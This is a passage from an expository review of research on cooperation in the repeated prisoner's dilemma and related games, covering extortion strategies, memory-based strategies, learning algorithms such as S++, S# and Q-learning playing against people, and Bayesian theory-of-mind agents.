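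A simpler explanation could be that people were reciprocating. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone playing tit-for-tat would always cooperate with a generous program, because these programs cooperate first and continue as long as their partner does. The same person would end up in permanent mutual defection with an extortioner, even without noticing the unequal split or wanting to punish anyone. The experiment shows that extortion does badly against people who reciprocate, but it can't fully separate a sense of unfairness from a habit of reciprocating.

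McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the two strong conditions and rejected the alternative explanation that people were merely learning to earn more, because such learners should come to cooperate with both programs. Cooperation started at about 31% in both conditions, but by the last three rounds it was 85.4% with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one. A simulated learner designed to pursue fairness as well as joint earnings reproduced the reluctance to cooperate fully with extortioners, while a purely selfish one did not.

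### When extortion paid

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn how a randomising opponent behaves, and that people might play differently if they knew their opponent was a computer. They had 256 students in Zhejiang play either the strong extortioner or the strongly generous program from the earlier experiment. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last. Half of the students knew that they were playing "a fixed computer program", while the others heard only that they had a fixed opponent. Each of the eight combinations had 32 students.

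| Rounds | Told about the program? | Which program earned more | Cooperation with extortioner over time | Cooperation with generous program over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend | Rose |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell | Rose |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose | Rose |

Extortion earned more than generosity only when students both played 500 rounds and knew about the program, averaging 2.94 points per round compared with 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs in that condition averaged more than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation earns. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Over the whole game, they cooperated about equally with the two programs, at 68% and 65%.

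The results of the two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result with 60 rounds and no disclosure. Playing 500 rounds without disclosure increased the advantage of generosity, so more time to learn can't explain the reversal on its own. Neither can disclosure, because in the 60-round games, students who knew about the program still cooperated more when it was generous. Disclosure eliminated the difference only in the 500-round games, although McAvoy and colleagues write that it disappears once people know they are playing a computer.

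Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. In support of this, students who knew about the program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. But these students were told that it was "a fixed computer program", so they also knew that their opponent would not change its strategy. By Press and Dyson's reasoning, that is reason enough to stop resisting, whether the opponent is a machine or a person. The experiment had no condition with a human opponent known to follow a fixed strategy, so it can't separate the two explanations.

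A program that earns more through extortion isn't necessarily a better partner. In the one condition where the extortioner earned more than the generous program, the relations that the programs enforced between the two players' scores imply that students earned about 1.65 points per round with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. Each pair's combined score was also lower with the extortioner, at about 4.6 points compared with 5.0. Even when a person always cooperates, an extortioner of this kind cooperates in only 64% of rounds.

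### Extortion between people

When people play one another, extortion seems to depend on a special advantage. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds, sometimes with a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead. Students cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% with it. Some students competing for the bonus behaved much like extortioners and did not become more lenient when their partners resisted. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the group without the bonus, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the advantage was a stronger position in the game. Stronger players who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for those who didn't, while their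 partners' average fell from 22.1 to 16.1.

More information about past behaviour can also make extortion easier. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a trust game in which only one of the two players had an incentive to exploit the other. Players in that role met a new partner each round. Some partners saw only what the player had done in the previous round, and others saw how often the player had cooperated so far. A player could profit by cooperating only some of the time, say 75%, while still making cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

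When partners saw a player's full record, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them, compared with none of 27 when partners saw only the last move. The full record let players build a reputation for being just cooperative enough, and it let partners punish anyone who fell below that level. Partners who saw only the last move couldn't tell from a defection whether a player cooperated 75% of the time or never.

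### When longer memory helps cooperation

The memory theorem compares scores within a single pair of players. Other theorists study which strategies spread through a population where players copy high scorers and new strategies occasionally appear at random. Extortion does poorly in such populations because two extortioners who meet end up defecting and earn 1 point each. Strategies with longer memory often do well.

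Glynatsi and colleagues explain how a longer memory can support cooperation without making defection profitable. In their simplest game, a player who cooperates gives the partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c. A strategy that counts the partner's defections over the last n rounds, and always cooperates if there are none, keeps cooperation stable if each defection lowers its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). If b = 2c and n = 2, it can cooperate up to 75% of the time after one defection and 50% after two. Each defection stays in memory for n rounds, so at the minimum reduction it lowers the partner's expected payoff by n × c/(nb) × b = c, exactly what the partner saved by defecting. The total punishment is the same as under a one-round rule but is spread over more rounds.

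In simulations, players with two or three rounds of memory cooperated more than those with one. Most of the benefit disappeared when strategies could count defections but not track when they happened. The strategies that evolved tended to punish a recent defection more heavily than an older one. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) gives a more general reason for the advantage: longer memory increases the number of strategies that can keep cooperation stable, especially in small groups.

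The advantage depends on how long the game lasts and how often players make mistakes. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) models players who interact with their neighbours in a network. Longer memory promoted cooperation mainly when another round was likely, because short games give players little history to use. When games were short or errors were common, strategies based only on the partner's moves did better than those that also used the player's own.

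In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of memory-one players, who remember only the previous round. Populations of 1,000 reached the highest possible payoff in every version of the prisoner's dilemma he tested, as long as new strategies appeared often enough. Populations of 100 often failed to. Players needed two rounds of memory in many snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner and the pair may have to learn to take turns. When Nowak restricted players to nearly deterministic strategies, they needed two rounds in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Some randomness, such as the occasional forgiveness of generous tit-for-tat, can apparently make up for a short memory.

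A simple strategy can also use a long history. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that keeps a running tally of how often the two players have made the same move, and cooperates once the tally passes a threshold. The rule takes account of the whole game without storing individual rounds, and in the paper's simulations it outperformed a range of strategies with one or two rounds of memory.

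Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained programs by trial and error to look for successful strategies with two rounds of memory. The resulting strategy was close to tit-for-tat. It copies the partner's last move, except that it overlooks a defection in the first round and cooperates after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection. In simulated populations of about 50 players, adding this strategy raised the average payoff from 1.78 to 2.94 points, while adding a form of generous tit-for-tat raised it to 2.44.

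These gains came from 20-round games, in which recovering from a bad start matters a great deal. The two exceptions would not help after a slip later in the game. Two players following the rule would then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do, so they would never trigger the second exception, which requires both to defect in the same round.

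## Algorithms that learn which strategy to play

Researchers designed most of the strategies described so far for a single game, the prisoner's dilemma. A machine that deals with many people in many situations may face other games, and it may have no information about its partner. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, set out to build an algorithm that could find a good strategy in any two-player game, with any partner, within a few dozen rounds. They built S++, which learns which strategy to play, and S#, which does the same but can also talk.

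### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

There are 144 kinds of game in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Crandall and colleagues had 25 existing algorithms play one another in all of them, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. At each length they ranked the algorithms on six measures, such as average score, worst-case score and survival in a simulated population. The table shows eight of the 25, and its last column averages all 18 ranks.

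| Algorithm | Rank by average score at 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully (pushes for the outcome that pays it most) | 3, 2, 1 | 4.8 |
| Memory-one strategy evolved in simulations | 6, 9, 13 | 9.5 |
| Q-learning (learns by trial and error) | 17, 17, 7 | 14.4 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 11, 14, 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 19, 23, 11 | 17.2 |
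| Win-stay-lose-shift | 9, 17, 24 | 17.6 |
| Random moves | 24, 25, 25 | 24.4 |

Generalised tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift do well in prisoner's dilemmas, but over 50,000 rounds they did hardly better than random moves. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the strategies' failure to adapt. Even a slow learner such as Q-learning has time to improve in a game that long.

A rule that works well in one game can do badly in another, such as chicken. In the version used by Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) in *Learning in Repeated Games*, both players get 0.84 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. Against a partner that never yields, a player who retaliates by also refusing to yield gets nothing, while one who yields gets 0.33 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the better reply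 to a constant defector. Win-stay-lose-shift is badly suited to games that reward taking turns, because it repeats any move that has just scored well, which is when a player taking turns should switch.

Algorithms that minimise regret, a core method in champion poker programs, also did badly. Regret is the extra amount a player could have earned with a different strategy if the partner's moves had stayed the same. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret, because defection earns more against any fixed series of moves. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, proposed a different measure, disappointment, which accounts for how the partner would have responded. The constant defector averages about 1 point per round when cooperation would have earned 3, so its disappointment is about 2.

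No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment with an unknown partner. Crandall imagines a partner who cooperates for 100 rounds and then keeps cooperating only if the other player's first 100 moves match a secret sequence. A learner cannot find the sequence in time. The practical aim is therefore to do well with the kinds of partner a player is likely to meet.

As in Axelrod's tournaments, the rankings depend on which algorithms were entered. S++ was Crandall's own earlier design, and a few other entries were closely related to it. Bully's high rank may not carry over to play with people, because many learning algorithms give in to a partner that holds out for more than its share, whereas the volunteers in Hilbe and colleagues' extortion experiment often refused.

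### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ first computes a set of complete strategies, called experts, from the payoffs of the game. The version that played against people had 13 experts. Five offer different compromises and punish a partner who departs from the offer, and another five follow the same compromises without punishing. The remaining three include a cautious strategy that secures the highest guaranteed payoff and a simple learner that estimates the partner's habits and plays the best reply to them.

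In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players can compromise by both cooperating, which gives them 3 points each, or by taking turns defecting, which gives them an average of 2.5 each. S++ can also demand that its partner cooperate in every round while S++ cooperates in every other round, which gives S++ an average of 4 and the partner 1.5. Its set of strategies therefore includes some similar to generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson.

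The punishing experts keep a running total of what a partner has gained by breaking the agreement. Suppose the agreement is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, earning 5 points instead of 3. S++ then defects until the partner has earned less in total than it would have by keeping the agreement. If the partner cooperates in the next round, it gets 0, and the punishment ends with its total at 5 instead of 6. If it keeps defecting, it gets 1 point per round, and the punishment ends after two rounds with its total at 7 instead of 9. The same calculation works in any game because it uses only the payoffs.

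S++ then has to choose an expert. It calculates each expert's potential, meaning the highest payoff the expert could be expected to earn, and compares it with an aspiration level, the average payoff that the algorithm currently treats as achievable. It discards every expert whose potential is below that level, picks one of the rest and follows it for m rounds. Then it updates the aspiration level α using R, its average payoff over those rounds:

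new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the level changes.

Suppose, for example, that λ = 0.9, m = 5 and α starts at 4. Experts that aim for mutual cooperation have a potential of 3, so S++ excludes them and tries something more demanding. The partner resists, and S++ averages only 2 points over five rounds. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, α falls to 0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 2, or about 3.18, which still excludes mutual cooperation. Five more rounds at 2 points reduce α to about 2.70. Experts that offer mutual cooperation are then eligible again, but those that would take turns defecting are not. If the partner accepts mutual cooperation, S++ averages 3 points and α rises towards 3.

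S++ picks among the remaining experts using a method from an older algorithm called S. According to *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, S searches for a suitable target payoff and a behaviour that can sustain it, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. Once an expert meets the target, S++ doesn't need to find a better one, so mutual cooperation tends to continue once it pays that much.

S++ cooperates when cooperation is the best it can get, so it isn't especially generous. It takes advantage of a partner that gives in, and gives in itself if the partner refuses to. When two copies play Chicken, each first tries to make the other give in, and they settle on a fair outcome after this fails.

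### S++ with people

In their first study with people, Crandall and colleagues paired participants with S++, an older learning algorithm and one another in four games of at least 50 rounds. S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people cooperated no more consistently with each other. Because "cooperate" has no obvious meaning in some of the games, the researchers counted a round as mutual cooperation if it matched the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair and efficient compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players cooperate.

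Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program. S++ earned about as much from people as people earned from each other. Two copies of S++ playing each other did better than two people, who often failed to find a compromise.

Participants also played against a program similar to tit-for-tat, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not report those results because their paper was about learning algorithms. The results would have directly tested whether S++ gets more cooperation from people than a simple rule does.

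### Adding cheap talk

People rely on cheap talk (non-binding messages) to coordinate, but most learning algorithms can't produce intelligible messages because their internal states are just numbers. The experts in S++ are easier to describe because each has an offer, a expected behavior for the partner, and a response if the partner breaks the agreement. Crandall and colleagues used this structure to create S#, which selects messages from a fixed list according to what its current expert is doing.

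An expert that offers mutual cooperation, for example, first proposes it and threatens to punish a refusal. It praises a partner who complies. If the partner defects and profits, S# complains and says it will retaliate. It expresses pleasure as it retaliates, then says it forgives the partner and repeats the offer.

S# also uses its partner's proposals to choose among experts. When a proposed plan could meet the aspiration level, S# considers only experts consistent with that plan. If there are none, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. A dishonest partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# considers proposals less often from partners who break their own. It also stops talking to partners who repeatedly ignore its offers.

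The researchers ran three studies with S++ and S#, in which 220 participants played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. In some conditions, both players could send messages from the same list of 19 at the start of each round, and neither saw the other's message before sending their own. Without messages, S# is identical to S++.

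Talk doubled the proportion of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and helped pairs start cooperating sooner. S# sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages, and guessed that each was human about equally often.

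An earlier version of S#, which could talk but not listen, also did well in a game where each round consists of several moves. Two players take turns picking blocks from a shared set of nine. A fair split within each round gives each player 18 points, but they average 25 if they alternate from round to round who gets the best blocks (40 points) and who gets the leftovers (10). *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) had already extended the method to such games by reducing their huge number of strategies to a handful of experts. S++ usually failed to cooperate with people in these games, and the talking version earned substantially more than it did. The talking version was also installed in a small humanoid robot.

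### Which ingredient did the work

Crandall and colleagues credit S#'s success to its messages, its varied set of experts and its way of choosing among them. In a comparison of 25 algorithms, S++ with the full set of experts had a mean rank of 1.2, compared with 9.1 for EEE, a method that usually follows the best-performing expert but sometimes tries another at random, and 17.2 for Exp3. With a simpler set of experts, their mean ranks were 6.1, 15.7 and 20.9. S++ with the simpler set did better than either rival with the full set, which suggests that the way of choosing matters more than the variety of experts. However, all of these results come from games between programs, with no human players.

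Messages had the clearest effect when S++ played with people. Without them, S++ still had its experts and its method of choosing among them, but it did no better with people than other people did.

Two copies of S# cooperated much more consistently than two people, even when the people could talk. The researchers traced this to two human habits. Many participants defected after the pair had established mutual cooperation, which nearly always lost them points, and many broke promises. S# rarely did either, since its messages describe what its current expert is about to do. The researchers estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S#. This estimate assumes that the rest of their play would have stayed the same, but people who learned that promises were reliable might well have played differently.

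Loyalty and honesty don't require much sophistication, since tit-for-tat with a truthful stock message would provide both. In their preprint, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) stress that S# works without complex models of its opponent or higher-order theory of mind. Supporters of simple rules can therefore fairly cite the study. Supporters of more sophisticated agents can cite the comparison in which fixed rules failed across most games, and the fact that S# needed an understandable internal plan to produce relevant messages in a game its designers hadn't anticipated.

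The study did not test a version of tit-for-tat that could send the same messages as S#. If such a version had matched S# in the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit in that game would have come from the messages alone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a machine gains from stating its intentions, but much weaker evidence that it has to learn during the game. The case for learning is stronger when a machine must play many different games.

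### Q-learning compared with human play

Unlike S++, which starts with a set of ready-made strategies, Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, starts with almost nothing built in. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learning programs with pairs of people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs never played the people, so the study provides no direct evidence of how a person would respond to them.

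A Q-learning program with one round of memory keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each number estimates the long-run value of that move in that situation. The program usually makes the move with the higher estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After each round it updates one number:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round).

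Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, suppose the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 300. The program cooperates, receives 48 points and moves to a situation where the best estimate is 330. The new estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (48 + 0.9 × 330), or about 307, so the program becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after mutual defection.

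Kasberger and colleagues set the payoffs at 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. They varied the reward for mutual cooperation and δ. Each pair of programs trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The human figures come from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants. Each cell gives the cooperation rate for people, then the rate for the programs.

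| δ | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve conditions, and the difference was significant in eight. It was largest at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40, where most people cooperated and the programs almost never did. In that condition, grim trigger is the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is at least 27% likely to use it too, by the reasoning about doubtful partners in the first part of this report.

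The programs also cooperated differently from people. Where cooperation was most rewarding, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of the strategies people used. The programs often learned win-stay-lose-shift or a strange rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs that follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When mutual cooperation earns each player 48 points and mutual defection earns 25, they average 36.5 points per round. A partner that always defected against such a program would do slightly better, alternating between 50 and 25 points for an average of 37.5.

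The rule seems to arise by accident. Two programs that keep defecting gradually lower their estimate of defection's value until it drops below their untested estimate for cooperation. If both switch at about the same time, cooperation yields a high reward and its estimate rises. But the programs have learned to cooperate only after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, and the cycle starts again.

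More random exploration during training helped only where cooperation was already easy. With δ = 0.95 and a reward of at least 40, programs that explored heavily cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people. At δ = 0.9 with a reward of 40, extra exploration reduced their cooperation from 39% to about 20%. Remembering two or three rounds made no consistent difference. When ten programs trained in a group and changed partners between games, as people do in the laboratory, cooperation stayed below 10% in all but the two most favourable conditions. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

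These findings are less favourable to the algorithms than those in an earlier version of the paper, in which Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) found no clear answer as to whether people or programs cooperated more. Both versions concern one basic form of Q-learning, and other learners, such as S++, can reach cooperation far sooner. Still, the ability to learn doesn't guarantee cooperation, even between two identical learners with a billion rounds to practise.

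### Copying people or maximising profit

A learning program can also train on human data before it plays against people. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online, and each played ten repeated games with one of three kinds of partner. Some played with other people. Others played with an "imitator", which picked a past participant at random and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The rest played with an "optimiser", a reinforcement learner that had trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

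The payoffs were 120, 90, 40 and 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation if δ is at least 0.375. But if a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better choice only if δ is above 0.583. The experiment used values of δ above and below 0.583. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, excluding their first three games.

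| Partner | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Optimiser | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The optimiser always opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85 and never did at the lower values. It learned this threshold, which matches the theoretical prediction, through training alone. Below the threshold, more than half of people cooperated at the start of their first game with it, but far fewer did in the second, and almost none by the tenth. They had known from the beginning that it was a profit-maximising algorithm, so the sharp drop after one game suggests that they were responding mainly to its behaviour.

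The imitator played much as people do, yet people cooperated less with it than with one another, probably because of what they believed about their partner. Those beliefs could also explain why so many people did not cooperate in the first round at δ = 0.85 against a program that always did.

Training for profit did not work especially well either. The next table gives average points per round.

| | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
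|---|---|---|---|
| People playing people | 57.2 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
| Imitator playing people | 46.2 | 47.1 | 63.4 |
| Optimiser playing people | 47.2 | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| People playing the optimiser | 37.1 | 37.4 | 87.4 |

At every value of δ, the optimiser earned less playing with people than people earned playing with each other. At δ = 0.85 it also earned less than the imitator, while its human partners earned more than anyone else in the experiment. The 31-point gap between the optimiser and its partners means that people defected while it cooperated in at least 26% of rounds. The optimiser had learned from records of people playing other people, which contained no information about how people would treat an algorithm.

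## Agents that infer their partner's motives

None of the programs described so far works out why its partner acted, so none can tell a mistake from retaliation or an attempt at exploitation. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for telling these apart. It presents an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which estimates what its partner values and cooperates to the extent that the partner seems to value the same things.

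### How the Bayesian Reciprocator decides

The agent chooses the action with the highest utility. For agent i, utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and the sum runs over all other players. Bᵢⱼ is a belief, meaning the probability that i assigns to j having this same utility function. If Bᵢⱼ is 1, the agent values j's payoff as much as its own. If it is 0, the agent ignores j's payoff.

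The model includes two simpler types of player. A selfish player values only its own payoff, and an altruistic player values everyone's payoff equally, however others behave. They behave like the strategies "always defect" and "always cooperate", but they can play any game because they choose moves by their payoffs and don't need to know which move counts as cooperation.

Players can't see each other's types, so they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

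Suppose X and Y, both Reciprocators, take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 3. Each starts out believing there is a 0.5 probability that the other is also a Reciprocator, a 0.25 probability that it is selfish and a 0.25 probability that it is altruistic. For a Reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 and refusing is worth 0, so it gives. It does so whenever it puts the probability that the other is a Reciprocator above 1/3.

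Players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. With an error rate of 0.05, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the move a type would choose and 0.025 to the other move. (These don't quite add up to 1, but only their ratio affects the beliefs.) If Y refuses on the first turn, X's beliefs change as follows:

| Y's type | Belief before | Chance of refusing | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
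| Same type | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.93 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.00625 | 0.02 |

Giving is now worth only −1 + 3 × 0.05 = −0.85 to X, so X refuses too.

The same refusal matters less once Y has a record. If Y had given once before refusing, the two actions would cancel out, returning X's belief in "same type" to 0.5, and X would keep giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people put on first impressions. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, forgives the same share of defections from a stranger as from a long-standing partner.

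### Why the agent needs its partner's point of view

In the example, Y refused by accident and X refused in response. If Y considered only X's action, it would conclude that X was probably selfish, and neither would give again. To recognise the refusal as retaliation, Y has to consider what X believed about Y at the time.

The next table follows the game for two more turns. Each row gives the beliefs about the player who has just moved.

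| Turn | Move | Same type | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y refuses by accident | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 2 | X refuses | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Y gives | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | X gives | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

X's refusal on turn 2 improves its standing with Y. A Reciprocator and a selfish player would both refuse someone who seemed selfish, but an altruist would give, so the refusal is evidence only that X is not an altruist. Y therefore gives on turn 3, which restores its own reputation, and cooperation resumes after a single retaliation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating.

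This reasoning can go on forever, because Y's view of X depends on X's view of Y, which depends on Y's view of X. Modellers usually stop after a fixed number of steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this makes beliefs unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their agent relies on common knowledge instead. For each group of players, it keeps one set of beliefs, the beliefs an outsider would hold after seeing only what everyone in the group saw. X and Y therefore use the same events, those they both saw, to model each other's beliefs.

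The shortcut works only if the players saw the same thing. If X gives but Y perceives a refusal, each will assume that the other saw what it did, and their beliefs will diverge.

### Results in simulated populations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in evolving populations of ten simulated players. A program called the Game Generator produced a new decision for every interaction. One player could accept a loss to benefit one or two others, or do nothing. The losses, benefits and number of options varied.

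When the same players met repeatedly, selfish players did best in games of one or two rounds, and Reciprocators became the most common type in games of three or more. In nine-round games, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were errors. Higher error rates required longer games, because the agents needed more evidence to identify one another.

In other simulations, players never met the same partner twice but could watch each other's interactions. Reciprocators succeeded too if enough interactions were public, even with action error rates above 20%. They were much more sensitive to errors of perception, and selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Misperceptions leave observers disagreeing about what a player did, while an accidental refusal looks the same to everyone.

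The researchers also tested the Reciprocator against fixed rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and an extortionate strategy. Without the Reciprocator, cooperation survived only in long games with few errors and a high ratio of benefit to cost, and it broke down completely at error rates above 0.1. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most successful cooperative rule when players moved at the same time. Forgiver, which retaliates once and then returns to cooperation, was the most successful when they took turns. Adding the Reciprocator extended cooperation to shorter games, lower benefits and error rates two to three times as high. The Reciprocator used the same settings in both versions of the game and was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested.

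These results don't isolate the value of inferring motives, because every fixed rule in the contest remembered at most one round, while the Reciprocator's beliefs summarise the whole game. In the giving game above, a Reciprocator that has always given to its partner keeps giving unless the partner has refused more often than it has given. A short program could do the same by counting gifts and refusals, without any notion of motives, but the contest didn't include one. Some of the Reciprocator's tolerance for errors may therefore come from memory alone.

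### When the payoffs keep changing

A tally is less useful when the stakes vary. Suppose giving takes 4 points from the giver and delivers 5 to the partner. A Reciprocator with a belief of 0.5 that its partner is the same type refuses, because −4 + 5 × 0.5 is less than 0. It also expects another Reciprocator to refuse, so a partner's refusal is no reason to retaliate. The refusal raises its belief in "same type" to 0.66, since an altruist would have given. An agent that counted every refusal as a defection would punish the partner for a reasonable decision.

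In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul (2020) tested how much games must vary before inferring a partner's motives becomes useful. Their theory-of-mind agent estimates a single number, λ, which is the weight its partner places on the agent's payoff relative to the partner's own. A λ of 0 means the partner is selfish, 1 means it values both payoffs equally, and −1 means it is spiteful. The agent uses this estimate to predict the partner's next move, then chooses the best reply. Simulated agents played 100 rounds with each partner, with new payoffs in every round.

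When every game was some version of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat took over the population. It died out when the games could be any symmetric game, and it did no better than choosing at random in the full range of two-player, two-move games. A selfish version of the theory-of-mind agent, with a λ of 0 toward its partners, won in that last setting. It won by predicting what they would do, so the result shows that inferring motives is useful but doesn't show that it makes an agent cooperative.

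In *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi (2024) reports a broader comparison that varied both partners and payoffs. The theory-of-mind agent had a unique advantage only when partners stayed the same and payoffs changed every round. Tit-for-tat did best when every round was the same prisoner's dilemma. An agent that learned by trial and error did best when payoffs differed between partners but stayed constant within each 100-round game. When partners changed every round, nothing an agent learned about one partner was useful with the next.

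Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues excluded fixed rules from their changing-payoff simulations because, they argued, such rules need moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect". The Reciprocator's success there is less impressive as a result, because its only simple competitors were always selfish or always altruistic. The exclusion was also avoidable, since Qi adapted tit-for-tat to games in which players take turns choosing between two random divisions of payoffs. The adapted rule ignores the roughly three quarters of decisions in which a selfish player and a fully cooperative one would make the same choice. After any other decision, it becomes selfish or cooperative to match the partner.

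Qi compared tit-for-tat with a Bayesian agent that estimates its partner's λ and adopts a similar value itself. In the long run, the Bayesian agent made up 33% of the simulated population and tit-for-tat 27%, a small advantage for an agent that needs far more computation. The Bayesian agent's share rose to 47% when players could only roughly perceive how much a decision helped or hurt the person making it, as when they don't know whether someone lending an umbrella has a spare. Always defect then came second with 23%, and tit-for-tat fell well behind. Qi, Wang and Powell (2023), in *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios*, found the same pattern when both players' perceptions were unreliable.

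The next table shows how well pairs of identical agents cooperated, measured by each agent's average payoff per round. Full cooperation is worth about 0.399.

| Two copies of | Payoffs perceived exactly | Payoffs perceived roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.399 | 0.357 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.399 | 0.387 |
| Slow tit-for-tat | 0.399 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian agent | 0.398 | 0.396 |

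Slow tit-for-tat makes the same crude judgement as tit-for-tat but moves only about halfway toward its partner each time, so a single misreading does little damage. With copies of itself, it cooperated almost as well as the Bayesian agent. It was less successful in the population as a whole, and its scores fell furthest behind the Bayesian agent's against partners who were only moderately cooperative. When payoffs are uncertain, inference has an advantage in an evolutionary contest, but a simple rule that adjusts gradually can cooperate nearly as well with a cooperative partner.

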